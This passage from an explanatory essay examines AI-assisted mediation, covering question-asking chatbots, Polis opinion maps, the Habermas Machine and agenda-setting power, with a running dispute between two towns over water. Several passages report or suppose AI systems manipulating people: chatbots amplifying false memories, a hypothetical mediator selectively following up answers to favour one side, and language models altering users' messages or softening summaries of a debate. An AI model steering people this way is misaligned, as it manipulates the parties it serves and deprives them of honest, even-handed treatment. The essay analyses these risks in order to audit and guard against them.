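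Questions can also plant falsehoods. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a video of an armed robbery and then asked most of them 25 questions, five of them misleading. One was about a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot. People who had not been asked these questions later gave false answers about 10.8 per cent of the planted details. The rate was 21.6 per cent after a written survey and 26.8 per cent after a scripted chatbot, but these two rates did not differ significantly. It was 36.4 per cent when a chatbot also confirmed people's answers and elaborated on them. The Reflector's ban on praise should help to prevent this further increase, but a false premise can mislead people without any praise, as it did in the written survey.

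A questioner can steer someone without false premises by choosing what to follow up. Li and colleagues trace their chatbot's approach partly to motivational interviewing, a counselling method that draws out a client's own reasons for change instead of lecturing. *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot* (2025), which describes a system for smokers, says the counsellor should not be directive. Yet a session succeeds when the client talks more about changing than about carrying on as before. *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (2026) instructs a model to encourage such talk by asking open questions when the client begins to favour change, and by summarising selectively so that those remarks stand out.

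In *Can Conversational AI Counsel for Change?* (2025), a chatbot designed to improve people's diets asked 38 open questions in the early phase of its conversations, compared with four from a basic chatbot. Its users later expressed more motivation and commitment. It also offered far more encouragement, so the questions may not fully explain the difference.

This is useful to a smoker who wants help quitting, but a mediator that favoured Alder could use the same method on Birch's councillors. It would ask them to say more whenever they mentioned an advantage of Alder's plan and move on whenever they raised an objection. Everything it said would be an open question or a summary of the councillors' own words.

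A system may influence what people think about even when they feel in charge of their conclusions. *AI-Voyager* (2026) describes a tool that helps citizens examine proposed AI laws and suggests follow-up questions. One user felt that the AI "wasn't pushing me one way or the other". Another picked a suggested question about a bill's 60-day data retention provision and noticed that the bill did not require anyone to delete the data afterwards. A third said they would want to choose their questions more deliberately if the decision were real.

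### Follow-up questions and fixed lists

Auditors could check a mediator's transcripts for leading questions. *SparkMe* (2026), which presents an AI interviewer for research, defines a leading question as one that introduces new content, contains a presupposition or evaluates the previous answer. By that definition, the Reflector was allowed to ask leading questions. It told one opponent of facial recognition that a supporter might see quick identification of suspects as a necessary trade-off for public safety, and asked how such a person would think about privacy. This prompt introduced new content, but prompts of this sort also help people understand each other. The participant stayed firmly opposed, but acknowledged in the group discussion that the technology could help to find criminals and missing people.

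The definition also applies to one question at a time, so it would miss a mediator that questioned the two sides unevenly, as the Maryland code book would. To detect uneven questioning, an auditor would have to compare what the mediator asked each side and which answers it followed up on.

Fixing the questions in advance would prevent selective follow-up. In Li and colleagues' study, the people who wrote alone had, in effect, a fixed list of questions, and their discussions were no better than those of people who had watched a video. The benefit may have come from the chatbot's responses to what each person had said, which are also its best opportunity to steer. But the people who wrote alone also had no conversation partner, competing consideration or summary, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of follow-up questions.

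The model could pick each question from an approved bank, which might keep some of that responsiveness while ruling out loaded wording. To test this, researchers could give some people the model's choices and others random questions from the same bank. They could then compare the two groups' discussions to see whether the model's choices made them better, and the groups' final opinions to see whether those choices also pushed people in one direction on average.

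The Reflector supplied no facts, but it could also influence people through what they read, by naming the search they should run. Of the 53 people it prompted to look something up, 22 reported doing so. Those who searched moved by an average of 0.76 points before the discussion, more than people moved during it. The sample is small, and people who check may already be unsure. Still, a mediator for Alder and Birch that was barred from stating facts could suggest that one council look up "cost of water lawsuits" and the other "drought damage to orchards".

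## Position maps: Polis and the display of agreement

A chatbot that only asks questions can still steer people by choosing which answers to follow up on. A position map removes that opportunity because participants vote on one another's statements instead of talking to the mediator.

The best-known tool for making such maps is Polis, an open-source web application from 2012. Governments in Taiwan, Finland, Britain and elsewhere have used it to consult the public. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, collected data from 271 Polis conversations and analysed 119 of them closely. The median conversation among the 119 had 332 participants, 128 statements and 11 days of voting.

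Software and people share the mediator's role in these consultations. The software sorts the votes, and a convener, often a public body or a campaign group, decides what to ask, whom to invite and which statements to allow.

### From votes to a map

Suppose Alder and Birch invite all their residents to a Polis conversation about the reservoir. The convener writes a prompt and some opening statements, known as seeds. The process then works as follows:

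1. Each resident sees one statement at a time, such as "Both towns should ban lawn watering in dry years", and votes agree, disagree or pass.
2. Residents can add statements of their own, up to 140 characters long, but cannot reply to anyone else's. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, who helped to build the tool, say that leaving out replies makes it harder for individuals to drag a conversation off topic.
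3. The software stores the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Agreement counts as +1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0.
4. A statistical method called principal component analysis finds the two directions in which voting patterns differ most. Each resident becomes a point on a flat map, close to people who voted in a similar way.
5. A clustering algorithm divides the points into between two and five groups, and chooses the number that separates them best.
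6. The software picks out the statements that distinguish each group. It can also rank all the statements by how much support they have in every group, so that common ground comes first.

The software repeats these calculations as votes come in, and the convener can let participants watch the map change.

### Scoring common ground

Polis ranks common ground with a measure called group-informed consensus. For each group, the software estimates the chance that a member will agree with a statement:

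(agrees + 1) / (votes + 2)

It then multiplies all the groups' estimates together. The added 1 and 2 set the estimate at one half when nobody has voted, and stop one or two early votes from producing an extreme result. A pass counts as a vote, so it lowers the score as much as a disagreement does.

Suppose the software finds two groups. Group A consists mostly of Alder's residents and group B mostly of Birch's. Statement 1 would give Alder's orchards priority for the water, and statement 2 would ban lawn watering.

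| | Group A (98 votes) | Group B (48 votes) | All votes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 96 agree: 97/100 = 0.97 | 14 agree: 15/50 = 0.30 | 110 of 146 | 0.29 |
| Statement 2 | 69 agree: 70/100 = 0.70 | 34 agree: 35/50 = 0.70 | 103 of 146 | 0.49 |

Statement 1 has more votes, but statement 2 has the higher score because both groups like it fairly well. According to *Group Informed Consensus*, an explanation from The Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit behind Polis, the measure should prevent a "tyranny of the majority". One small group can keep a statement from scoring highly. If ten people formed a third group and all voted against statement 2, the group's estimate would be 1/12 and the statement's score would fall from 0.49 to 0.04.

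The Computational Democracy Project also warns that the score can vary a lot depending on how the software draws the groups. Suppose it splits group A into a group of 60 and a group of 38, and nobody changes a vote. Each statement has 59 supporters in the larger group, but in the smaller one statement 1 has 37 and statement 2 has 10. Statement 1 now scores 0.28 and statement 2 scores 0.19, so their order reverses.

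One alternative is to fix the groups in advance. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) ranks responses by the lowest level of agreement in any demographic group. Votes can't change those groups, but somebody still has to decide whether age, income or home town matters most.

Small differences in score can affect which statements are used. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) used Polis with about a thousand Americans to write principles for a language model. The participants' 275 statements scored between 0.04 and 0.96, with a median of 0.70. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 different ideas, which in effect set a pass mark of 0.723, just above the median.

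### Uber in Taiwan, and later uses

The most famous Polis conversation took place in 2015, when Taiwan was deciding how to regulate Uber. vTaiwan, a consultation process that civic technologists built with the government, invited taxi drivers, Uber drivers, passengers and the public to take part for a month. Moats and Tseng, in *Sorting a Public?*, count 1,737 participants, 196 comments and 47,539 votes.

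Small and colleagues describe two groups, one for Uber and one against, that disagreed about whether Uber's drivers were safer than taxi drivers and whether Uber already faced enough regulation. Both groups wanted drivers to carry liability insurance, and nearly everyone, including the taxi drivers, saw a chance to improve transport services in general. Some of this agreement depended on wording. The anti-Uber group tended to reject the claim that taxi drivers had bad manners, but did not dispute that taxi services could improve.

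The points of agreement helped set the agenda for a live-streamed meeting that August. According to Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber*, Uber agreed to encourage its drivers to get professional licences and to review its insurance with the transport minister. Taiwan Taxi Fleet, a taxi operator, promised better service in exchange for prices that could vary with demand. In May 2016 the government agreed to ratify the points of consensus. Audrey Tang, who helped moderate the meeting, set down one of these points. It made it legal to dispatch private cars through an app and dropped the requirement to paint them yellow, but let only yellow taxis pick people up on the street.

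The dispute continued, and Shareable reported rising fines for Uber drivers in 2016. Tang later said Uber had become a registered taxi fleet and never undercut metered fares. It is hard to know how much the map contributed to this, because the consultation also had a public meeting and a government willing to act on the results. But the map gave the meeting a list of points on which hostile groups already agreed.

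A convener can also use a map to find disagreements worth discussing. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (Yang and Bachmann, 2025) describes a vTaiwan consultation on AI regulation in which Polis identified five opinion groups. vTaiwan's procedure turns the groups and the most divisive statements into a decision tree for live discussion. Participants vote on those statements before and after the discussion, so the organisers can see whether participants' views have moved closer together. Gelauff's list of newer projects includes a 2025 Hawai'i state project on economic recovery and a 2025–26 version of Polis for the UK's Department for Education.

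### Choices behind the map

The convener's influence begins with the prompt. The Uber consultation's prompt asked whether Uber's service needed to follow the same laws as taxi companies. Moats and Tseng point out that this was a yes-or-no question, which may have made two opposing groups more likely. An open question about how to regulate Uber might have produced a different map.

Conveners in Gelauff's 119 conversations wrote a median of 23 seed statements before voting began, and 61 per cent of the conveners added more later. In the median conversation, the opening seeds made up 18 per cent of the final list. Participants therefore supplied most of the statements, but the seeds gave early arrivals their first idea of what the conversation was about. A convener who favoured Alder could open with ten statements about the value of orchards and one about household supply.

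Moderators then decide which of the participants' statements stay. About half of the conversations used strict moderation, which hides a new statement until a moderator approves it. Moderators rejected about 45 per cent of participants' statements across all conversations, but a few very large conversations raise that figure, and the typical rate was much lower. Participants never learn whether a moderator has rejected their statement.

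Some of this moderation is useful, since large groups produce many duplicates. Gelauff also found that rejected statements had drawn more passes than comparable ones, but not significantly more disagreement. This suggests that moderators mostly removed confusing or irrelevant statements rather than unpopular ones, although an average across many conversations could hide a biased moderator in one of them.

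Rewording is harder to detect. Early in the Uber consultation, the moderator deleted several long comments that criticised the government for failing to enforce the law. A shorter comment, which Moats and Tseng think the moderator probably wrote as a substitute, called on the government to suspend Uber and added that citizens did not need to express their opinions. It received more negative votes than any other comment. Some of those voters may have wanted the government to enforce the law but objected to the idea that the public should keep quiet.

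The software also decides which statement each person sees next. It draws statements at random, but gives each a weight:

priority = [a × (1 − p) × (1 + E) × (1 + 8 × 2^(−S/5))]²

Here *a* is the estimated share of voters who agree, *p* is the share who pass, *E* measures how strongly the statement separates people on the map, and *S* is the number of votes so far. The *S* term helps new statements get noticed, while the *a* term favours statements that people agree with. Gelauff calculates that after ten votes, other things being equal, a statement everyone agreed with gets 121 times the weight of one everyone disagreed with. A proposal that its first ten voters reject may therefore reach few others, even if a large group would have supported it.

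Between March 2025 and July 2026, a bug made Polis choose statements with equal probability instead of following this rule. Gelauff suggests that researchers could use the bug as a natural experiment on how much the usual weighting affects results.

### Missing votes and forced groups

In conversations that stayed open to new statements, the median participant voted on only about 15 per cent of the statements available. Polis fills each gap with the average vote of the people who voted on that statement. If most voters liked the lawn ban, the software places a resident who never saw it as if they mildly supported it. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, objects on democratic grounds that this attributes views to people who never agreed to them.

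Filling gaps with averages also pulls people who vote on few statements towards the centre of the map. Polis generally leaves out anyone with fewer than seven votes, and multiplies everyone else's distance from the centre by the square root of the total number of statements divided by the number they voted on. Someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements moves to twice their original distance. Small and colleagues call this adjustment "somewhat ad hoc" and admit that its assumptions don't hold, given how Polis selects statements. The filled-in votes affect the consensus score only indirectly, by helping to determine the groups on which it depends.

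The clustering always produces at least two groups, so even a town that agreed about almost everything would appear as two or more camps. In the Uber consultation, the software found four groups on the first day of official voting, three on the second and two by the third. Moats and Tseng argue that the final map looks more like a spectrum with two poles than two separate clusters, and that many comments had supporters in both groups. But their diagrams show only positive votes, so they may understate how divided people were.

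The number of groups also depends on the order in which votes arrive, because each calculation starts from the results of the last one. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes alone, the number changed in 42 of 112 conversations, usually upwards. Neither number is necessarily right. But splitting one group can reverse the ranking of two statements, so the order in which people voted might affect which statements appear as common ground.

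Someone then has to name the groups, since the software only numbers them. The labels "pro-Uber" and "anti-Uber" fit many of the comments, but at one point the algorithm also placed some comments about long-standing problems in the taxi industry with the anti-Uber group. If a convener called the two groups in the water dispute "Alder" and "Birch", the names would hide a Birch resident who sided with the orchards and make the dispute look more like a contest between towns than it was.

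Most of these choices leave some trace, which is an advantage over a private conversation with a chatbot. Polis can export anonymous votes, and Gelauff recommends that conveners run their own analysis after a conversation closes. Outsiders could do the same if the convener publishes the data. But the exports rarely show when a moderator acted or what each participant saw, and Gelauff could not use them to reproduce the reported groups.

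### How displays of agreement move people

A map can also change the opinions it measures. The Computational Democracy Project's *Criticisms of the Methodology* acknowledges that participants may see results while they are still voting. Conveners can show the full map, show only a few statements with their vote shares, or turn the display off. In 2021 Small and colleagues wrote that no study had examined how these settings affected what participants did.

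The closest evidence comes from *Narratives and Perspectives* (Govers, Sew and colleagues, 2026), in which 144 people read simulated social media discussions, some with AI summaries. Summaries that gave the percentages of commenters who agreed and disagreed moved people further towards the majority view than the comments alone did, without anyone having to argue for that view.

Polis displays the same kind of percentage, so it may well have a similar effect, though nobody in that experiment used a map or had a stake in a negotiation. Following a majority can be sensible if other people know something you don't, but it can distort the map when early voters are unrepresentative. If most of the first hundred voters come from Alder, residents who vote later may conform to Alder's view, and the consensus score will count their votes as independent support.

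The obvious remedy is to hide the results until voting closes. Polis's designers built the live display on the theory that seeing common ground helps people make progress on deadlocked issues, so if they are right, hiding the results would make that progress harder. Conveners could test both ideas by showing the map to a random half of participants and comparing how the two halves vote.

### When a language model describes the map

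The original Polis algorithms do not process language. Small and colleagues note that the same method would work if people voted on pictures or recordings. The algorithms therefore cannot describe statements in a slanted way, though they can show them in a slanted order.

A language model that summarises the map for councillors brings that risk back. It has to choose which statements to mention, what to call the groups and how serious the disagreement should sound. Govers and colleagues also tested summaries of this kind, written in prose instead of percentages. The summaries made polarised threads look more balanced than they were, and people changed their opinions less as a result. In the water dispute, a summary saying "Residents raised concerns on both sides" might be accurate even if nine in ten residents opposed a plan.

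A designer who wants a neutral display must therefore choose between percentages, which are easy to check but encourage conformity, and prose, which may soften that pressure by giving a false impression of the debate. A fixed template, such as "70 per cent of group A and 70 per cent of group B support this statement", would remove the model's choice of words but keep the pressure to conform.

A summary can also affect what people write next. *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* (Heseltine, Bail and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on simulated social media in which AI summaries improved the quality of users' comments but made the comments more similar to the summaries. If this happened in Polis, a model's description of the first week's votes could shape the statements that residents submitted in the second. Letting a model tidy up those statements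 would also risk changing the views they express. The Oxford Internet Institute reports research by Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) in which language models systematically altered the direction of users' messages on contested topics.

Putting the summary after the statements and votes might reduce its influence. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, showed 278 people an AI summary and customer reviews of the same products, in varying order. The summaries had more influence when people read them first, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. Participants rated the reviews as more helpful than the summaries and often underestimated how much the summaries had affected them, so labelling a summary as AI-generated may not be enough to offset its influence. The effect on residents could be smaller, because they probably have firmer views about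 their water supply than about a dog leash, one of the products in the study.

The choice of what to include in a summary matters even without a language model. Gelauff cites a randomised trial by Venkat (2024) that compared Polis's summary of a discussion with summaries from other algorithms. Participants felt better represented by a summary from an algorithm based on social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences, than by the Polis summary.

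### What a map cannot do

Polis needs dozens of people and tens of statements to work well. It could map the opinions of residents in Alder and Birch, but it would be of little use to just two mayors. Most mediations involve too few parties to cluster.

A standard map also doesn't find trades between issues. Suppose nine in ten people in Alder want priority for the water in May, and nine in ten in Birch want it in August, but only two in ten in each town support the other's claim. Each statement would score about 0.18 and rank low. A package that gave Alder priority in May and Birch priority in August might win 70 per cent in both towns and score 0.49, but it would appear on the map only if somebody submitted it. The votes would give few clues that it was possible, because Polis records whether people agree with a statement, not how much they care about it. Taiwan Taxi Fleet's exchange of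 better service for flexible prices emerged at the public meeting, where the parties could bargain.

Even a list of popular statements may not add up to an agreement. Residents of both towns could support lower water bills, a new pipeline and no tax increase when the councils can't afford all three. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) contrasts Polis, which describes disagreement, with systems that aim for a shared position on which a group can act. To turn the map into such a position, a person or an AI system has to draft a group statement.

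The map also does not show why people voted as they did. One resident may support a lawn ban to save the orchards and another because it seems fair to treat both towns alike. Their votes look identical, but the first might stop supporting the ban if Alder found another source of water, while the second would want to keep it. A mediator could find this out by asking them, whereas on Polis they would have to submit their reasons as separate statements and hope enough people voted on them.

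## Drafted statements and option menus: the Habermas Machine and the power of the list

A map can show where the residents of Alder and Birch agree, but somebody still has to write the text that both councils would sign. The Habermas Machine gives that job to language models. Google DeepMind named it after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher known for his theory of democratic discussion. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. The machine is a restricted mediator because it can only show people statements written on the group's behalf and can't converse with them, but it has a lot of freedom over wording and selection.

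### From private opinions to a group statement

In most of the experiments, groups of about five people considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They never exchanged messages with one another. Each question took about 15 minutes:

1. Each person privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words, usually with reasons.
2. A language model writes 16 candidate statements for the group, based on these opinions.
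3. A smaller model predicts how each person would rank the 16, judging by what that person wrote.
4. A fixed voting rule, the Schulze method, combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner.
5. The machine repeats this to produce several winners. The participants rank them, and the same voting rule picks the group's favourite.
6. Each person privately criticises the favourite. The machine writes revised statements, and the group votes again.
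7. Everyone chooses between the first favourite and the revised one.

The researchers trained the writing model on statements that earlier participants had rated highly, and the predicting model on earlier participants' rankings.

The voting rule matters because majorities can contradict one another. Suppose nine residents rank three plans for the reservoir:

| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
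|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Pipeline | Rationing | Metering |
| 3 | Rationing | Metering | Pipeline |
| 2 | Metering | Pipeline | Rationing |

The pipeline beats rationing by 6 votes to 3, rationing beats metering by 7 to 2, and metering beats the pipeline by 5 to 4, so every plan loses to another. The Schulze method resolves this by comparing chains of victories, where each chain is as strong as its weakest victory. Metering's direct win over the pipeline has a strength of 5. The pipeline's chain to metering runs through rationing, with victories of 6 and 7 votes, so it has a strength of 6. The pipeline therefore ranks above metering. It also ranks above rationing, so it wins.

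The method also prevents near-copies of a statement from splitting its vote. It uses only the order of people's preferences, so nobody gains by exaggerating how much they dislike an option.

### How the drafts compared with human ones

To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. The mediators received training and could earn a bonus for every statement the group preferred, but they were not professionals. The other members saw one statement from the human and one from the machine, with no round of criticism, and preferred the machine's 56 per cent of the time.

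The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, and people tended to like longer statements. But participants still agreed more strongly with the machine's statements after the researchers adjusted for length. A separate panel of 155 raters found them clearer, more informative and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. The panel saw no significant difference in how fairly the two kinds of statement summarised the group's opinions, or in whether they included the minority view.

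The machine's margin of 56 to 44 over amateurs is fairly modest, and the amateurs could not ask anyone a question. But the machine ran on Chinchilla, a 2022 model far weaker than current ones.

Tessler and colleagues also removed parts of the machine to find out which ones mattered. They report in their 2026 paper that the simulated election did the most to produce statements that groups strongly endorsed. Much of the machine's usefulness therefore comes from predicting what each person will accept.

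The criticisms helped too. In three large experiments, people preferred the revised statement to the first one 64 to 68 per cent of the time. They might have done so only because it came later and they had put some effort into it. To check, the researchers had another 245 people write criticisms, and found that people ranked statements from a machine that had read the criticisms above statements from one that had not.

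### Opinions moved closer together

Before and after the process, participants rated their agreement with a position on each question, such as "Taxes are too high". The researchers scored each group by the gap between the percentages on the two sides, so a group split four to one scores 60 and a unanimous group scores 100. The average score rose by about eight points. In the first large experiment, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23 to 39 per cent. When asked directly, participants said their view had moved closer to the group's in 30 per cent of rounds and had not changed in 60 per cent.

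The Habermas Machine did not address arguments to participants, tell them why they were wrong, or send different messages to different members of a group. Its group statements could still include reasons that participants had given in their opinions, and the researchers asked participants to rate the quality of each statement's argument. The machine would therefore be allowed under a rule against arguing with a party, but not under a rule against any text that contains reasons.

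### Why they might have moved

One possible explanation is that people simply learned what the others thought. To test this, the researchers had 372 people, in 75 groups, read and rate each other's opinions instead of group statements. Agreement in these groups did not change, a significant difference from the groups that used the machine. But these groups also skipped the round of criticism, so they had one less chance to think about the question. We therefore cannot tell from this comparison how much of the effect came from the statement and how much from writing about it.

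Groups that saw a higher share of statements favouring the majority did not move significantly further towards it. This is some evidence against another possible explanation, that people in the minority gave in after reading several such statements.

Conformity is harder to rule out. Many of the machine's statements are written in the first person plural, as what "we" believe. This may put pressure on a dissenter even if the reasons are weak, much as a percentage on a map can. People who read each other's opinions could also work out where the majority stood, but nobody had presented it to them as the group's shared position. Researchers could test for conformity by showing some groups the full statement and others only its conclusion. If both versions changed people's views equally, the reasons probably did not cause the change.

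The effect may not depend on AI. In an exploratory analysis, views also converged in the rounds where the human mediator's statement beat the machine's.

The most worrying explanation is that the model favoured certain positions. Tessler and colleagues ran a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of 200 people from the UK, in which every group discussed the same nine questions. Groups often moved in the same direction. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, for easier entry for asylum seekers from 39 to 51 per cent, and for encouraging national pride from 42 to 57 per cent. Opinions on Brexit did not change.

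If the model had a political slant, groups that received more slanted statements should have moved further. The researchers found no significant relationship between the two. A simple left-wing or right-wing slant also seems unlikely to increase support for both asylum seekers and national pride. But comparing groups with one another would miss a slant that the machine gave to every group equally. Running the same assembly with a different model would be a better test.

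Tessler and colleagues (2026) also found that participants almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. That is good news about their experience, but the GPT-4o experiment showed that such impressions are weak evidence about influence.

### What happened to minorities

A mediator that maximises approval could write for the majority and ignore everyone else, so the researchers estimated how much weight the minority's opinions had in the machine's group statements. They used a language model to convert each opinion and statement into a list of numbers, then measured where it fell on a line between "agree" and "disagree". The minority made up 29 per cent of the divided groups on average, and its opinions had a weight of 29 per cent in the first statements. After the round of criticism, the weight rose to 36 per cent.

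The likely reason is that the first statement leaned towards the majority, so the minority had more to criticise. This makes criticism a valuable safeguard, but the measurement is rough. Scores on this line correlated at only 0.64 with people's own ratings of their positions, and they do not measure whether a statement includes the minority's most important point.

Giving minority views extra weight in the statements also did not stop minorities from losing support. The majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of the rounds that began with a disagreement, and the minority grew in 20 to 26 per cent. A concession in the statement may even make it easier for dissenters to accept the rest. The figures are consistent with either a fair compromise or an effective sales technique.

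### Whether agreement is the right goal

A statement can represent everyone fairly and still be the wrong goal. In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe accepts that AI can help people deliberate but has doubts about a machine that generates consensus. According to the summary in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026), Volpe argues that Habermas saw consensus as a precondition for the right kind of discussion, not as something discussion should be organised to produce.

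On one view, people who argue in earnest already accept some shared terms, such as that everyone may speak and that a good reason counts no matter who gives it. A conclusion they reach on those terms has authority because of how they reached it. If a model instead selects a text by predicting what people will endorse, the text might have the same words but lack that authority.

A statement that everyone endorses can also be too vague to act on. Both councils could endorse "a fair share for farms and families" and still disagree about every litre. Low and colleagues studied HABERMOLT, a platform where people's AI delegates deliberate for them, and found that the statements that best represented the participants tended to be vague. Two AI judges rated how easily a policymaker could act on the results, and gave the platform's own method 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5. They gave 3.9 and 2.9 to a model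 that was simply told to be specific, but its statements generally represented people less well.

In a related criticism, Palomo Hernández argues in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that the design overrates agreement and reduces participants to writing opinions and rating statements in private, without ever having to answer each other.

Tessler and colleagues' 2026 paper discusses many of the same issues as Volpe's article, but it is not a direct reply, because they first presented it in April 2025, before the article came out. They use "common ground" to mean propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily believing them. A group statement can record where people agree and disagree, and so prepare the agenda for a later negotiation or vote. The group can also criticise or reject anything the machine proposes.

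They also concede that private mediation may fail to build trust and empathy between people, which could matter when those people have to carry out their agreement. With larger groups, they add, a machine that maximises approval might produce short, bland statements. They also acknowledge that the system assumes people give their sincere opinions. That assumption is optimistic when water rights are at stake.

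This answers Volpe only in part. A statement may record disagreement, but nothing in the design requires it to, and the machine's training rewards approval. Zaghouani proposes that every draft name the conflicts it leaves unresolved and link each clause to the contributions behind it. Participants could then challenge a clause that misrepresents them. The proposal still needs testing, but it would stop a mediator from presenting a disagreement as settled just because the wording is agreeable.

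### The power to propose

Even a mediator that drafts fairly worded statements has agenda power, the power to decide which options people choose from and in what order. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978), the economist Thomas Romer and the political scientist Howard Rosenthal showed how large this power can be.

Suppose Alder and Birch set up a joint water board, and residents vote on its annual budget. The median resident wants to spend $100 per household, but the board wants to spend as much as it can. The board makes one proposal, and if residents reject it, the budget will be $60 per household.

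Assume that each resident prefers whichever budget is closer to their ideal. A budget of $60 is $40 below the median resident's ideal of $100, so that resident will accept any larger budget under $140. The board can propose $139 and win, because everyone who wants more than the median resident will vote for it too. A majority then freely approves a budget far above what the median resident wanted, though no one has lied or argued.

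If *M* is the median resident's ideal and *R* is the budget after a rejection, the board can get almost

*M* + (*M* − *R*) = 2*M* − *R*

as long as *R* is below *M*. The worse the fallback, the more the board can get:

| Budget if residents reject the proposal | Limit on what the board can get | Excess over the median resident's ideal |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | $180 | $80 |
| $60 | $140 | $40 |
| $90 | $110 | $10 |
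| $100 | $100 | None |

Romer and Rosenthal tested the theory on Oregon school budgets in papers published in 1979 and 1982. A school district could raise taxes up to a legal limit without a vote, but needed its voters' approval to exceed it. If they refused, the district had to manage on what the limit allowed. In some districts that was too little to keep the schools open, so the theory predicts that the school board could get approval for an especially large budget. Romer and Rosenthal estimated that spending in these districts was roughly 17 to 44 per cent higher than the median voter wanted.

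The estimate depends on a statistical model of what the median voter wanted, since nobody could observe that directly. Districts with very low limits may have differed from others in ways that raised spending. The simple model also leaves out that a school board could hold another vote after a defeat. Still, the Oregon results suggest that control over a single proposal can be worth a lot of money in real elections.

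### Longer lists, open lists and better fallbacks

The water board's power comes from making the only proposal, so an obvious remedy is to give residents several options. If the ballot offered $80, $100, $120 and $139, and residents voted on each pair, $100 would win. In this model, the option closest to the median resident's ideal always wins such a vote.

But a longer list doesn't help residents if the board controls what is on it. If the board offers $125, $130 and $139, residents will choose $125, which is only a little better for them than $139. A list limits the board's power when its options cover the whole range, regardless of how many there are.

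The voting rule also affects which option wins. Suppose 60 per cent of residents want to spend about $100 and 40 per cent want $139. The board could list $99, $100 and $101 alongside $139. If each resident has one vote, the three moderate options might get 20 per cent each, and $139 would win. The Schulze method prevents this because similar options do not split the vote.

A second remedy is to let the parties add options. If any resident can put $100 on the ballot, it will beat everything the board proposes. This works well when people disagree along a single line, such as how much to spend. When a dispute has several dimensions, there may be no option that beats all the others, as with the pipeline, rationing and metering. Whoever controls the order of the votes can then choose the winner. A chair who wanted metering would first put the pipeline against rationing, and then put the winner,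 the pipeline, against metering. A chair who wanted rationing would start with metering against the pipeline, and then put the winner, metering, against rationing. The parties could remove this power by voting on all the options at once, under a rule they had agreed in advance.

The right to add options also matters only if people use it. HABERMOLT lets users correct anything their AI delegates have written, but Low and colleagues found that only 8 of the 91 users whose delegates the platform hosts had ever revised an opinion. Letting the delegates add statements themselves may be more promising. In ten test deliberations, two AI judges assessed whether the winner from the delegates' own list represented participants better than a statement written by a single model. The delegates' winner was preferred in 62 per cent of one judge's clear verdicts and 93 per cent of the other's. When delegates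 instead chose from 15 statements written by a central model, the winner was preferred in only 24 and 36 per cent. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the delegates had built their own list over several weeks, and the two judges differed a lot. But the results give some reason to think that open lists can improve the outcome as well as limit the mediator's power.

The third remedy is a better fallback. If the budget after a rejection is $90 instead of $60, the most the board can get falls from almost $140 to almost $110. The two towns might agree, for example, that last year's water shares will continue until they settle, so neither has to accept a bad proposal in a dry month.

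People's beliefs about the fallback matter as much as the fallback itself. If the board convinced residents that a rejection would leave only $40, it could get almost $160. Human mediators sometimes overstate the danger of deadlock, as Coben described, and a mediator that also writes the proposals would gain from doing so in the same way as the board. A rule against advocacy should therefore cover predictions about what will happen if talks fail, even when they look like plain information.

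### Who writes the Habermas Machine's list

The Habermas Machine gives people more choice than the water board does, since they rank several statements and criticise the favourite. But one model writes all the statements. Participants never see the candidates that lose the simulated election, and they cannot add their own. At the end, they choose between two statements. They can give both a low rating, but the procedure doesn't let them reject both.

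Tessler and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They prevented exact duplicates among the 16 candidates but did nothing else to make them diverse. A fair election among 16 versions of Alder's plan would still produce Alder's plan. The round of criticism lets Birch object, but the machine determines what effect the objection has. If Birch's councillors could put their own text into the election, they would depend less on the machine to represent their view.

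Mass deliberation could give the machine's early choices more influence. For a group of 1,000, Tessler and colleagues suggest forming 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each, and then combining the tables' statements in two further stages. People could inspect the statements at every stage, which would help with oversight. But an idea supported by one person at each table might disappear from all 100 statements in the first stage, even though 100 people support it.

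Somebody also has to choose the question. For the experiments, a language model generated 10,000 questions from 175 examples, and the researchers reduced them to about 5,500. Palomo Hernández objects that this puts an AI system in charge of the political agenda. The objection is weaker for the citizens' assembly, where the nine topics came from issues that earlier participants had rated as important. But in a real dispute, choosing between "How should the towns share the reservoir?" and "Should Birch stop growing?" could matter more than any later choice of words.

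*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) sets out five levels of democratic involvement, graded by how much control an organisation gives to a democratic process, including control over the question. At the first level, the organisation decides when to consult people, chooses the question and interprets the answers as it likes. At the third, it has to carry out the result, and at the fourth, certain events trigger a process automatically. By this standard, a council that used the Habermas Machine whenever it wanted advice would have given up very little power, however well the machine drafted statements.

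### A list that represents every large group

When a mediator writes the list, designers can at least require it to represent people in proportion to their numbers. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) developed a method for this in *Generative Social Choice*. Social choice theory usually assumes a fixed set of candidates, but their method allows any statement a language model could write. It selects a short list, called a slate, instead of one winner.

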